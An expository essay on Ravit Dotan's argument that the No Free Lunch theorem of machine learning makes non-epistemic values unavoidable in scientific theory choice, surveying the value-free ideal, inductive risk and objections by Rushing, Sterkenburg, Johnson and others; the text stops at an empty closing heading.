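# Ravit Dotan on theory choice, non-epistemic values and machine learning

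## The dispute over values in science and what Dotan set out to show

Ravit Dotan is a philosopher who studies the role of values in science and artificial intelligence. She earned a PhD in philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, and later co-founded and directed the Collaborative AI Responsibility Lab at the University of Pittsburgh, according to the broadcaster GBH's profile *Ravit Dotan, PhD*. Her company, TechBetter, advises organisations on the responsible use of AI.

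In 2020 Dotan published *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, which uses a theorem about learning algorithms to argue that scientists cannot choose between theories without values that have nothing to do with truth. She also co-wrote two papers on values in machine learning itself. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) examines how some kinds of model come to dominate the field. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri, Card and colleagues, including Dotan, searched influential papers for the values behind them. On the podcast *Pondering AI*, Dotan recalled that her interest began when she heard engineers say their work contained no values, although philosophers had been arguing about values in physics, biology and the social sciences for about a century.

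### Theory choice and the value-free ideal

Theory choice means deciding which of several theories to accept, given the evidence. Most discussions start from a list by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn named five marks of a good theory:

- accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations;
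- consistency, both with itself and with other accepted theories;
- scope: it reaches well beyond the observations it was built to explain;
- simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected;
- fruitfulness: it leads to new findings.

Scientists can share all five values and still disagree. Copernicus's system, with the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a stationary earth to explain falling stones and water pumps. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position on a given night took about as much calculation in either system, but to describe the rough shape of planetary motion, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. In chemistry,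 even accuracy favoured different theories on different points. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Kuhn concluded that accuracy alone is seldom or never enough to settle a choice between theories.

Kuhn's criteria are usually taken to be epistemic values. Dotan's abstract for the 2018 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, defines these as heuristics "presumed to make it more likely that the chosen theory is true". Any other ground for preferring a theory is non-epistemic, such as that accepting it would protect public health or that applying it takes few resources. A value such as equality can sometimes favor the truer hypothesis, for example when the rival is a crude stereotype. Sikorski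 (2024), in *Values, bias and replicability*, therefore reserves "epistemic" for values that promote truth systematically. Consistency qualifies because no inconsistent hypothesis can be true.

Despite its name, the value-free ideal still allows epistemic values to influence whether scientists accept a claim, but no others. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, takes the usual formulation from the philosopher Heather Douglas: such judgments should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". Both sides of the dispute accept that social values can play a role elsewhere in research, as when someone studies cancer to save lives or an experiment on people is ruled out on ethical grounds. They disagree about whether those values should influence which answers scientists accept. The ideal concerns what scientists should do, so a survey showing that many of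 them fall short would not refute it.

### Earlier arguments against the ideal

One line of attack collects historical cases and draws on underdetermination, the fact that the same data fit more than one hypothesis. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* is a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon, which fit guilt but also fit innocence if the suspect had used the knife for cooking. Reaching a conclusion therefore takes something besides the evidence, and historians and philosophers have found cases where social values played that role. In the 1980s, for example, feminist anthropologists pointed out that the evidence did not settle whether hunting or gathering mattered more in human evolution. Their colleagues had mostly studied hunting, supposedly the men's work.

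As Elliott notes, such a case shows that values do influence science, but not that this influence is permissible. A defender of the ideal can tell the anthropologists to suspend judgment until there is better evidence. The philosopher Justin Biddle replies that gaps like this are so common that waiting to close them all would be hopelessly impractical. He is probably right, but this is a point about practice, and a defender could still hold that a scientist with unlimited patience ought to wait.

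According to the argument from inductive risk, how much evidence scientists should demand for a hypothesis depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, with the harm that may follow. Richard Rudner gave a version of the argument in 1953, and Douglas revived it in 2000. Her example is a chemical that may cause cancer. Wrongly calling it dangerous leads to needless regulation, while people fall ill if scientists wrongly call it safe.

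A textbook calculation shows the mechanism. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the chemical causes cancer. Let *a* be the cost of a false alarm and *b* the cost of a missed danger. Calling the chemical dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and calling it safe has an expected cost of *pb*. Calling it dangerous is the cheaper course when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The threshold is 0.1 if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 if the false alarm is nine times as bad. With *p* at 0.4, two careful scientists with the same evidence could reach opposite verdicts simply because they weigh illness against regulation differently.

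Richard Jeffrey's classic reply, made in 1956, is that scientists need not reach a verdict. They can report that *p* is 0.4 and let policy makers decide. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, collects the answers to this. The statement that *p* is 0.4 is itself a claim that scientists accept on incomplete evidence and may get wrong. To reach it, they had to choose how to gather and analyse the data, and each choice carried its own risks. They could hedge further, but a heavily hedged report is of little use, so deciding how far to hedge means weighing usefulness against the risk of error. These answers are persuasive where health or money depends on the result. They are much less persuasive elsewhere, because Douglas's argument covers only cases where someone can foresee that a mistake would do non-epistemic harm. It is not obvious what that harm would be if cosmologists misjudged the age of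 a distant galaxy.

Helen Longino challenges the distinction itself. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she doubts that the values on Kuhn's list indicate truth in every context, and compares them with a list drawn from feminist writing about science. Both lists include empirical adequacy, which is roughly Kuhn's accuracy, but they then diverge. Kuhn's list includes agreement with accepted theories, while the feminist list includes novelty. Kuhn also lists simplicity, commonly read as positing few kinds of entity, whereas the feminist list favours "ontological heterogeneity", which gives different kinds of thing equal standing. If accepted accounts of biology and society leave out what women contribute, preferring hypotheses that agree with those accounts helps preserve the omission, even though agreement with accepted theories seems a clearly epistemic value. In *Are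 Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson has since applied similar arguments to machine learning programs.

If Longino is right that no list of values is purely epistemic, then nobody can choose theories by epistemic values alone. Dotan could not simply adopt this argument, because her own thesis is that *non-epistemic* values are essential to theory choice, and stating it requires distinguishing the two kinds.

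### Where the debate stands

Most specialists now reject the ideal. Brown speaks of a near consensus among philosophers of science who work on values, and Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values in Science*, say it is widely accepted that the ideal is untenable. They also list recent attempts to rescue some version of it, including papers by Menon and Stegenga (2023), Parker (2024) and Levy (2025). Some defend the ideal for social reasons, because they want science to remain a source that people with very different politics can all rely on.

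Sikorski argues that rejecting the value-free ideal licenses bad science. He imagines two scientists who test a medical product for side effects and get the same inconclusive data. One grew up in a town with high unemployment, thinks of the jobs the product would bring, and demands strong proof of harm. The other has a family history of serious illness and accepts weaker proof. They publish opposite conclusions, and by Douglas's standards neither has done anything wrong. Sikorski also gives a real example, research on the industrial chemical bisphenol A. Industry-funded studies tended to use a strain of rat that is less sensitive to it. None of these studies found that it caused cancer, whereas 90% of government-funded studies did. To critics who say that nobody can live up to the ideal, Sikorski replies that no jury is perfectly impartial either, yet impartiality is still worth aiming at.

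The example of the two scientists repeats the threshold calculation but treats their disagreement as a scandal. Critics of the ideal can accept that the scientists would disagree and deny that this is scandalous, provided both are open about their standards. The rat example is weaker than it looks, since an animal that barely reacts to a chemical is a poor test of it whatever one's values are. Still, Sikorski is right that anyone who allows social values into science should explain which uses of them are legitimate. Much of the current literature addresses this question, which it calls "managing" values. Dotan's interests moved the same way. She told *Pondering AI* that after a while she no longer wanted to show that values were present, because that was clear to her, and wanted to know how to handle them well.

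### Why Dotan turned to a theorem

The 2020 paper belongs to the earlier stage, when the aim was still to show that values were present and had to be. Dotan sided with the critics of the ideal, but in the 2018 abstract she worried that too much of the discussion consisted of examples. A defender can easily dismiss these by replying that cases in which social values affected a result may show only that scientists are sometimes imperfect. The defender can also point out that the cases tend to come from social science, biology or environmental studies, which are closely tied to practical and political interests, so values may matter there but not in more theoretical fields.

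The two objections affect some of the arguments above more than others. The hunting and gathering case is vulnerable to both. The appeal to human imperfection does not answer the argument from inductive risk, which concerns what a conscientious scientist ought to do, but the restriction to loaded fields applies directly to it, for the reason the galaxy example illustrates. Longino's thesis is general, but her rival list of virtues comes out of feminist work, which a sceptic could treat as another special case.

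A mathematical theorem avoids both complaints because it holds for everything within its scope, whoever is reasoning and whatever the subject. Dotan chose the No Free Lunch theorem, which is roughly the result that no learning algorithm does better than any other on average over all possible problems. She reasoned that machine learning is an attempt to formalise inductive reasoning, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, and that its results apply to every empirical science to the extent that the attempt succeeds.

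The relevant kind of machine learning is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. For example, to build a program that tells poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, someone might gather a basketful and record the colour of each cap and whether the stem has a ring. An expert then labels each mushroom as poisonous or edible. These labelled records are the training examples. A learning algorithm uses them to produce a rule for labelling mushrooms, called the trained model. A program could label the whole basket correctly by memorising it, so a better test is how accurately the model labels mushrooms that were not in the basket. Its error on those is called the off-training-set error.

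Suppose that every poisonous mushroom in the basket had a red cap and a ringed stem, and every edible one had neither. One algorithm returns the rule "red caps are poisonous", and another returns "ringed stems are poisonous". Both rules fit the basket perfectly, but they classify a red-capped mushroom without a ringed stem differently.

This is a small example of underdetermination, and it shows how Dotan connects the two subjects. The labelled examples stand for the evidence and the trained model for the hypothesis. The learning algorithm is a procedure for theory choice, since it selects one hypothesis from the many that fit the data. An algorithm that always returns the shortest rule consistent with its examples would turn Kuhn's value of simplicity into a mechanical procedure. Picking a rule at random is also a procedure, though it seems a poor one.

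The match is imperfect because a scientific theory usually does more than assign labels to cases. In Longino's example of particle physics, the observable content is a set of predictions about what detectors will register, and the claims about the particles go well beyond it. The mushroom rule contains no further claims of this kind, such as claims about toxins. So the theorem applies most directly to the predictions theories make. That may not weaken Dotan's argument much, since one would expect evidence to have the most force in prediction. If values are unavoidable even there, they are probably unavoidable in the rest of a theory too.

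In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Dotan makes claims of varying strength based on the theorem. She holds that it *entails* that predictive accuracy is not enough to favour one theory over others, and that it *challenges* any purely epistemic justification for relying on the other traditional virtues, such as simplicity. She presents bringing in non-epistemic values as the *natural* way to meet that challenge, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is the only way.

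## Why predictive accuracy alone cannot choose a theory

The mushroom example can be used to prove a small version of the No Free Lunch theorem (NFL). If every cap is either red or brown, cap colour and ring make four kinds of mushroom. The basket held two of them: red with a ring, all poisonous, and brown without a ring, all edible. Nobody has yet seen the other two kinds, red without a ring and brown with a ring. Assuming that the mushrooms of each kind are either all poisonous (1) or all edible (0), there are four possibilities for the unseen kinds, with the red kind listed first: 00, 01, 10 and 11.

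Four rules fit the basket, one for each possible truth. "Red caps are poisonous" predicts 10, and "ringed stems are poisonous" predicts 01. The rule that a mushroom needs both features to be poisonous predicts 00, and the rule that either feature is enough predicts 11. The table gives the number of errors each prediction would make.

| Prediction | Truth 00 | Truth 01 | Truth 10 | Truth 11 | Average error |
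|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Predicting 11 produces two errors if the truth is 00, one if it is 01 or 10, and none if it is 11. That makes four errors in eight labels, an error rate of one half. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order.

The result does not depend on there being only two unseen cases. Pick any unseen case and any prediction for it. Every possible truth has a partner that differs from it on that case alone, so exactly half of the truths that fit the data agree with the prediction. The average error on the case is therefore 1/2, and so is the average over all unseen cases. With *k* possible labels instead of two, the same reasoning gives

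average of err(*A*(*S*), *f*) over all *f* that fit *S* = 1 − 1/*k*.

Here *S* is the set of training examples, *A*(*S*) is the trained model that algorithm *A* returns, *f* is a possible truth, and err is the off-training-set error, the share of unseen cases that the model gets wrong. *A* does not appear on the right-hand side, so every algorithm has the same error rate, which is that of blind guessing.

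Dotan relies on the version of the no-free-lunch theorem in Schaffer (1994), *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, which says that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, holds back part of the training data and picks the algorithm that makes the fewest mistakes on it. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that makes the most. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, drew the consequence that each method outperforms the other for equally many possible truths.

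All methods tie exactly only if every mistake counts the same. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that this assumption is unreasonable where predictions come in degrees, and notes that Wolpert's version of the theorem fails when the thing predicted is a quantity. Suppose a temperature lies somewhere between 0 and 10 degrees and all values are weighted equally. Always guessing 5 is off by 2.5 degrees on average, while always guessing 0 is off by 5. Scientists often predict quantities, so the literal claim that all methods tie is too strong for much of science. But earlier temperatures still don't help with the prediction, because the best guess is 5 whatever they were.

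The equal weights matter much more. If the truth 11 has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, predicting 11 has an expected error of 20%, predicting 00 has 80%, and the two mixed predictions stay at 50%. Some unequal weights preserve the tie, such as 0.4 each for 00 and 11 and 0.1 each for 01 and 10, because each unseen kind is still as likely to be poisonous as edible. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, found that expected performance evens out only under symmetries of this sort, and saw no reason to believe in advance that our universe has them.

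### From algorithms to hypotheses

Dotan explains that the weights are "meant to reflect the fact that we make no assumptions about the generator", which is whatever process in nature attaches labels to cases. She assumes only consistency with past data, so she excludes any rule that mislabels the basket. In her view, replying that the real world plainly favours some truths over others "just pushes the bump under the rug", because that claim needs a justification too.

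Dotan first argues that if average error measures how likely a hypothesis is to be accurate, then all hypotheses that fit the data "are equally likely to be accurate", so we cannot use predictive accuracy to choose between them. Predictive accuracy here means accuracy about cases not yet observed. All four mushroom rules are already fully accurate in Kuhn's sense, which is agreement with existing observations.

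NFL is a theorem about algorithms, but Dotan's published paper applies it to hypotheses themselves. In her 2018 abstract, she had applied it to procedures for choosing theories, which she said were all equally likely to produce true hypotheses. In the paper, she argues that one could compare algorithms by their efficiency, or by how often the letter A appears in them, but that NFL compares what they produce. She concludes that, "loosely speaking", its point is that all hypotheses have the same average expected error. Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, deny that the NFL theorems entail this.

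Treating an algorithm and a hypothesis as interchangeable seems harmless when the data are fixed. The algorithm then returns a single hypothesis and has the same error as that hypothesis, so each row of the table describes both. When the data vary, the algorithm returns different hypotheses, and its average error across all the data sets may differ from the error of any one hypothesis. Dotan can avoid this difficulty by using only the fixed-data version of the argument, which is also closer to the position of a scientist with a particular body of evidence.

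The move from averages to likelihoods is harder to defend. The rows of the table have the same average as a matter of arithmetic, but concluding that the four rules are equally likely to be accurate requires assuming that the four truths are equally probable, or at least symmetrical in the way just described.

### Rushing's objection

In 2022 the philosopher Bruce Rushing criticized this assumption. He argued that Dotan's reason for the equal weights is the Principle of Indifference, the rule that possibilities one knows nothing about should get equal probability. For four tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the rule gives each of the sixteen possible sequences a probability of 1/16. Its best-known flaw is Bertrand's paradox, in which the probabilities depend on how one describes the possibilities.

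Rushing imagines Reggie, a data scientist at a factory that makes cubes, who knows only that no side is longer than 2 cm. A customer describes a cube and asks how likely it is that its side is at most 1 cm. Reggie treats this as a labelling problem with two labels. By the No Free Lunch theorem, no algorithm can be expected to do better than 1/2, so she reports a probability of 1/2. The next customer asks about the area of a face, in four bands of 1 cm² each, from 0 to 4 cm². The same reasoning gives each band 1/4. A third customer asks about volume, in eight bands of 1 cm³ each, from 0 to 8 cm³, and each band gets 1/8.

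Reggie then notices that a cube has a side of at most 1 cm exactly when each face has an area of at most 1 cm² and the volume is at most 1 cm³. She has given the same proposition probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

The conflict does not depend on the bands, although the later customers' questions called for finer answers. Rushing adapted the story from an example of Bas van Fraassen's, and the conflict arises even for the single question of whether a side is at most 1 cm. Spreading the probability evenly over side lengths from 0 to 2 cm gives a probability of 1/2. Spreading it evenly over areas from 0 to 4 cm² gives 1/4, and over volumes from 0 to 8 cm³ gives 1/8.

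This conflict affects Dotan's claim about hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that all the unseen cubes have sides of at most 1 cm, and another is that all of them are larger. If Reggie weights side lengths equally, the two hypotheses have the same expected error. If she weights volumes equally, the first has an expected error of 7/8 and the second has an expected error of 1/8. So whether the two hypotheses are equally likely to be accurate depends on whether she describes the cubes by side length or by volume, and the theorem does not determine which description to use.

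Rushing puts this as a dilemma. If Dotan makes no assumptions, she may describe the situation in any of these ways, and her probabilities contradict one another. If she picks one description, she has made an assumption about the problem, and the equal weights are no longer justified, because they were supposed to express the absence of assumptions.

Rushing then considers a possible defence of Dotan. Henri Poincaré and later E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the Principle of Indifference by appealing to symmetry. They looked for a measure of the possibilities that stays the same under shifts and changes of scale, and spread the probability evenly by that measure. Van Fraassen concedes that this works for the cubes, but shows that a similar puzzle about a mixture of wine and water has no such symmetry. Other critics have argued that the method either narrows the original problem or needs an experiment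 to settle which symmetry applies. An experiment would not help Dotan, whose scientist is supposed to know only the data already in hand.

Another defence uses a version of NFL with weaker requirements, which Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint proved in 2005. It requires equal weights only among truths that give each label to the same number of cases, as 01 and 10 do. Rushing replies that redescribing the cases would cause the same trouble inside each group. A plainer difficulty is that the theorem concerns algorithms that search for a best option, and the tie does not carry over to labelling. Under the weights of 0.7 and 0.1 used above, 01 and 10 have equal weight, yet predicting 11 still beats predicting 00.

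Dotan could also agree that somebody has to choose a description, and claim that non-epistemic values enter through this choice. Rushing calls that defence circular. A scientist would presumably want the description that represents the world most accurately, and Dotan cannot use NFL to rule this out, because the theorem has no consequences for accuracy until a description has been chosen. Rushing seems right that the burden of proof is on Dotan, but the objection does not show that accuracy can pick out a description.

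### A world with nothing to learn

Even if one description were clearly the right one, equal weights would be an odd way to express ignorance. If we give equal weight to every sequence of 0s and 1s of some great length, exactly half of those that begin with a hundred 1s continue with another 1. After observing a hundred 1s, we would therefore still give even odds that the next digit is a 1, just as someone certain that the sequence came from a fair coin would.

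Schurz objects to NFL because, over infinite sequences, equal weighting gives probability zero to all the worlds in which a good method of learning outperforms inferior ones, although there are uncountably many such worlds. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) report that the same weighting gives probability 1 to sequences that no computer program could generate and in which 1s make up half of the total in the long run. Someone who adopts these weights is therefore certain that there is no pattern to find, rather than undecided about it. Rao and colleagues made much the same point in 1995, when they wrote that adding up performance over all possible truths is relevant "only in a uniformly random universe".

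Wolpert's answer, which resembles Dotan's remark about the bump, was that anyone who prefers unequal weights has to justify them, and that the algorithms tie again if one averages over all the ways of assigning weights. Schurz responds that this averaging repeats the assumption of equal weights, applying it to the ways of assigning weights. In the mushroom case, averaging evenly over every way of dividing the weight among the four truths favours none of them, so each gets 1/4.

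Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that Wolpert has shifted the burden of proof, since equal weights need as much justification as unequal ones and he gives none. They also question why one should assign probabilities to possible truths at all. This second objection seems to me more damaging to Dotan's version of the argument. A scientist who made no assumptions would not assign any weights, even equal ones, and without weights the hypotheses have no expected errors to compare.

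### What follows without any weights

Some impossibility results don't require weights. Rushing discusses one that goes back to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. For any computer program that predicts the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence follows a definite rule and another program could learn it. So no program can learn every learnable sequence.

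Rushing accepts results of this kind and agrees that they bear on theory choice. But Rushing sees no reason to think that we live in a world where our best methods fail, and doubts that we do.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a similar result for labelling, from a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. For any algorithm that sees at most half of the possible cases, there is a learning situation in which its expected error, over seen and unseen cases together, is at least 1/4, while another algorithm makes no errors.

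In the proof, every case is equally likely to come up. At least half of the cases are unseen, and the earlier reasoning shows that the average error on those, over all labellings, is 1/2. The average error over all cases is therefore at least 1/4. If every labelling gave an error below 1/4, the average would be too, so at least one labelling must give an error of 1/4 or more. An algorithm that always returns that labelling, whatever the data, makes no errors when that labelling is the true one. It succeeds by luck, but the theorem only requires that it succeed. The proof averages over labellings only as a way of counting, so it doesn't require anyone to believe that they are equally probable.

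Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025, uses results like this to repair the first step of Dotan's argument. Sterkenburg agrees with the critics that the claim about equal expected accuracy depends on a question-begging assumption of complete randomness. But Dotan needs only the weaker claim that a scientist must supplement predictive accuracy with further assumptions, and this follows from versions of NFL that do not assume equal weights. No algorithm that works from the data alone does well in every situation, so anyone who relies on one is betting on some situations rather than others. Machine learning researchers call the assumptions behind such a bet the algorithm's inductive bias, a term that does not imply prejudice.

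With this repair, Dotan can no longer say that all hypotheses consistent with the data are equally likely to be accurate, only that the data do not rank them. This claim is less striking, and Sterkenburg regards it as a more precise statement of ordinary underdetermination. But it avoids Rushing's dilemma, because it assigns no probabilities that a change of description could alter. It also does not require Dotan to show that our world is hostile to learning. Rushing may well be right that it is not, but a scientist who relies on that belief has already added an assumption to the data.

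## From accuracy to non-epistemic values

If the data equally support every rule that fits them, a scientist needs another reason to choose one. Simplicity seems like a good one. The rule that red caps are poisonous mentions one feature of a mushroom, while the rule that only red caps with ringed stems are poisonous mentions two, so simplicity favours the first.

Dotan then asks why simplicity should count. Philosophers usually class simplicity and scope as epistemic because they expect theories with these virtues to be more accurate. But if Dotan's first step is right, nobody who starts from the data alone can expect the simpler rule to do better on unseen mushrooms. She concludes, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, that if virtues other than accuracy are to count, "we need to justify them without relying on accuracy". Consistency can be justified this way, but it can't decide between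 the four mushroom rules because all of them are consistent.

Dotan's remark about pushing the bump under the rug also applies to the reply that nature itself is simple. This hypothesis goes beyond the data, and anyone who supports it with the past success of simple theories is again reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

Third, Dotan argues that non-epistemic values are "natural candidates" for deciding between rules when the data don't settle the choice. Someone gathering mushrooms for a family meal wants to avoid poisoning, so they could adopt the rule that either feature is enough to make a mushroom poisonous, the only one of the four rules that warns against both unseen kinds. In her 2018 abstract, Dotan goes further and says that theory choice involves such values even when scientists restrict the range of possible data sets, as they do in real life.

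### A defence of simplicity

There is one defence of simplicity that does rely on accuracy. Suppose a learner has a fixed list of *N* rules and picks whichever makes the fewest mistakes on *m* examples, which come independently from the same source as future cases. By a standard result of statistical learning theory, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

error of the rule picked ≤ error of the best rule on the list + √(2 ln(2*N*/*δ*) / *m*).

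With 16 rules, 1,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the last term is about 0.11. With 2¹⁰⁰ rules it is about 0.38, and it takes roughly 11,300 examples to bring it back to 0.11. So a shorter list of rules gives a better guarantee, whatever pattern the data follow. Sterkenburg therefore treats simplicity, meaning a restricted set of hypotheses, as a provable precondition for a guarantee of accuracy.

This guarantee gives only limited support to the defender of purely epistemic choice, because it compares the rule picked only with the best rule on the list, which may itself be bad. The guarantee is the same for sixteen bizarre rules as for sixteen sensible ones, so somebody still has to decide what goes on the list.

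### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out that reasoning from observed to unobserved cases presupposes that nature is uniform. The obvious evidence for uniformity is that nature has been uniform so far, but relying on this evidence presupposes uniformity. Many writers regard the No Free Lunch theorem as a modern version of this problem. Dotan maintains that the theorem's challenge is distinct from Hume's problem and also from other forms of underdetermination. The second claim conflicts with Sterkenburg's view that the theorem is a more precise statement of underdetermination.

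Johnson accepts Lauc's argument that the NFL theorem is closer to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955) than to Hume's problem. Goodman argued that assuming the future will resemble the past helps little, because there are so many ways in which it could. For example, "red caps are poisonous" and "ringed stems are poisonous" both assume that unseen mushrooms resemble the ones in the basket, so granting Hume's principle doesn't settle which to choose. But Goodman's riddle is itself a form of underdetermination, so Lauc's argument supports only half of Dotan's claim.

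The version of NFL with equal weights is a stronger claim than Hume's or Goodman's. It assigns all the hypotheses the same expected error, whereas Hume argued only that we cannot justify expecting one to do better than another. But the stronger claim depends on the equal weights, which are the most doubtful part of the argument. Without them, Sterkenburg's view seems right, and Dotan's argument is then open to the standard objections to arguments from underdetermination.

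### Knowledge of the domain

Scientists usually have some knowledge of a subject besides the data, and it can narrow the choice. Sterkenburg's example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the program makes few mistakes on labelled examples. LeCun's team took its examples from zip codes on mail passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office and reduced each digit to a grid of 16 by 16 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2²⁵⁶ possible images, so any training set leaves almost all of them unseen.

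The team used facts about shapes to narrow the possibilities. One can recognise a shape by combining small local features. A feature that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere, and a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. So the network applied the same small detectors across the image. A detector that covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights, and the patch fits into the grid in 144 positions. A separate detector for each position would need 3,600 weights in total, while a single shared detector needs 25. Sharing also prevents the network from learning many strange rules, such as looking for different strokes in different corners.

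The engineers relied on the assumption that a 7 is still a 7 when it moves because they expected it to make the network accurate. This assumption is a claim about the world, which can be true or false, and Sterkenburg sees no reason to call it a value. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue more generally that the no-free-lunch results treat learning algorithms as purely data-driven, whereas many standard algorithms need the user to supply a model for each application. One can then justify the algorithm relative to that model without claiming that it works everywhere.

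Dotan's best reply is to ask how the engineers knew about shapes. They or others must have generalised from shapes they had seen, and that generalisation also needs justifying. But if she presses the demand this far, it becomes Hume's demand to justify induction, which no empirical belief can meet. That includes the beliefs people need in order to act on their values. A mushroom gatherer who wants to avoid poisoning has to assume that the toxins which made people ill last year will do so again. Dotan therefore needs to accept some background knowledge, which will sometimes give purely epistemic reasons for preferring one hypothesis to another. Her conclusion can still hold for the many choices that background knowledge leaves open. LeCun's team knew a good deal about shapes, but this did not determine every detail of the network.

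### Does a gap justify using values?

Even if the evidence and all the relevant background knowledge support two hypotheses equally, it does not follow that values may legitimately decide between them. In *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science*, Intemann (2005) examined several interpretations of the claim that feminist values could play a legitimate role in justifying theories, and argued that none follows from a logical gap between theory and observation.

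Sterkenburg applies the point to Hume. If Hume showed that inductive assumptions have no ultimate justification, then moral and political values cannot provide one either, since otherwise they would solve the problem of induction. In the mushroom example, wanting to avoid poisoning is a good reason not to eat a brown mushroom with a ringed stem, but it is not evidence that the mushroom is poisonous.

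A defender of Dotan might answer that theory choice is something scientists do, and that actions need practical reasons. Johnson similarly suggests that justification has to stop somewhere, that deciding where to stop is a pragmatic decision, and that pragmatic decisions depend on non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes that designers of algorithms must make such a decision. Hume thought that people expect nature to be uniform by instinct, and someone who follows an instinct need not have decided anything.

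A better answer adds an ethical premise. Elliott describes what he calls the contingency argument, which starts from the many choices that logic and evidence do not settle, such as how to categorise the things under study or how to build a model. Some of these choices have large effects on society. Scientists arguably have a duty to consider the major foreseeable effects of their actions, so they ought to consider ethical and social values when making such choices.

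This argument supports a claim about what scientists *ought* to do, which NFL cannot, and it would justify Dotan's third step wherever it applies. But it only applies where a choice has foreseeable social effects, so it doesn't cover questions like the age of a distant galaxy. Intemann's objection therefore seems the most damaging of the objections to the third step, because the best reply to it lacks the generality that made Dotan's argument distinctive.

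### Automated science

Sikorski and Liu think that machines already show how science could work with epistemic values alone. They cite the Robot Scientist, which Ross King and colleagues presented in 2004. In *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2024), Gower, Korovin and colleagues define a robot scientist as a combination of AI and laboratory robotics that can test hypotheses with real experiments. King's system proposed hypotheses, designed and carried out experiments, and interpreted the results. In Sikorski and Liu's view, only epistemic values influenced how it constructed and tested hypotheses.

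King's Robot Scientist was an early system. By 2026, AI agents were designing and interpreting experiments in machine learning research and proving long-open conjectures in mathematics. If the argument works for the Robot Scientist, it should apply to much more research now.

It is not clear that it works. King's team used the system to investigate what yeast genes do, and it took cost into account when selecting experiments. Sikorski and Liu could reasonably answer that cost affected only which experiments the system ran, not which hypotheses it accepted. But people also had to decide what form its hypotheses could take and when a result counted against one. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning always needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything. When philosophers ask whether an algorithm is value-laden, Sterkenburg takes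 them to be asking about the choices of the engineers who designed it. A machine can run without consulting any moral or practical value and still depend on a choice that somebody made for practical reasons. The existence of a working robot doesn't settle the original question of whether designers could make all these choices on epistemic grounds.

### Johnson's alternative

Johnson cites Dotan's paper as reaching similar conclusions, but Dotan's argument requires that epistemic values can be separated from non-epistemic ones, and Johnson denies that they can. She develops Longino's position into two arguments. The first is that preferring simplicity to a rival virtue needs a justification. An engineer justifying that preference will probably appeal to the program's purpose and the setting in which people will use it, and these depend on social and political facts.

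The second argument is that a virtue can take on values from its social context. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the sleeping drug Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, although the clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity. The trial researchers assumed that everyone had the same kind of metabolism, and because their society treats men as the standard case, they assumed the male kind.

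A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that the assumption was false and that better trials would have exposed it, so the researchers needed greater accuracy rather than different values. Johnson's account does help explain why the assumption seemed harmless for so long. Sterkenburg objects instead that her argument depends on there always being a particular social setting. Theorists developed general learning rules, such as picking the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, to understand accurate prediction, and an engineer in any setting can appeal to their results.

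### Convenience and politics

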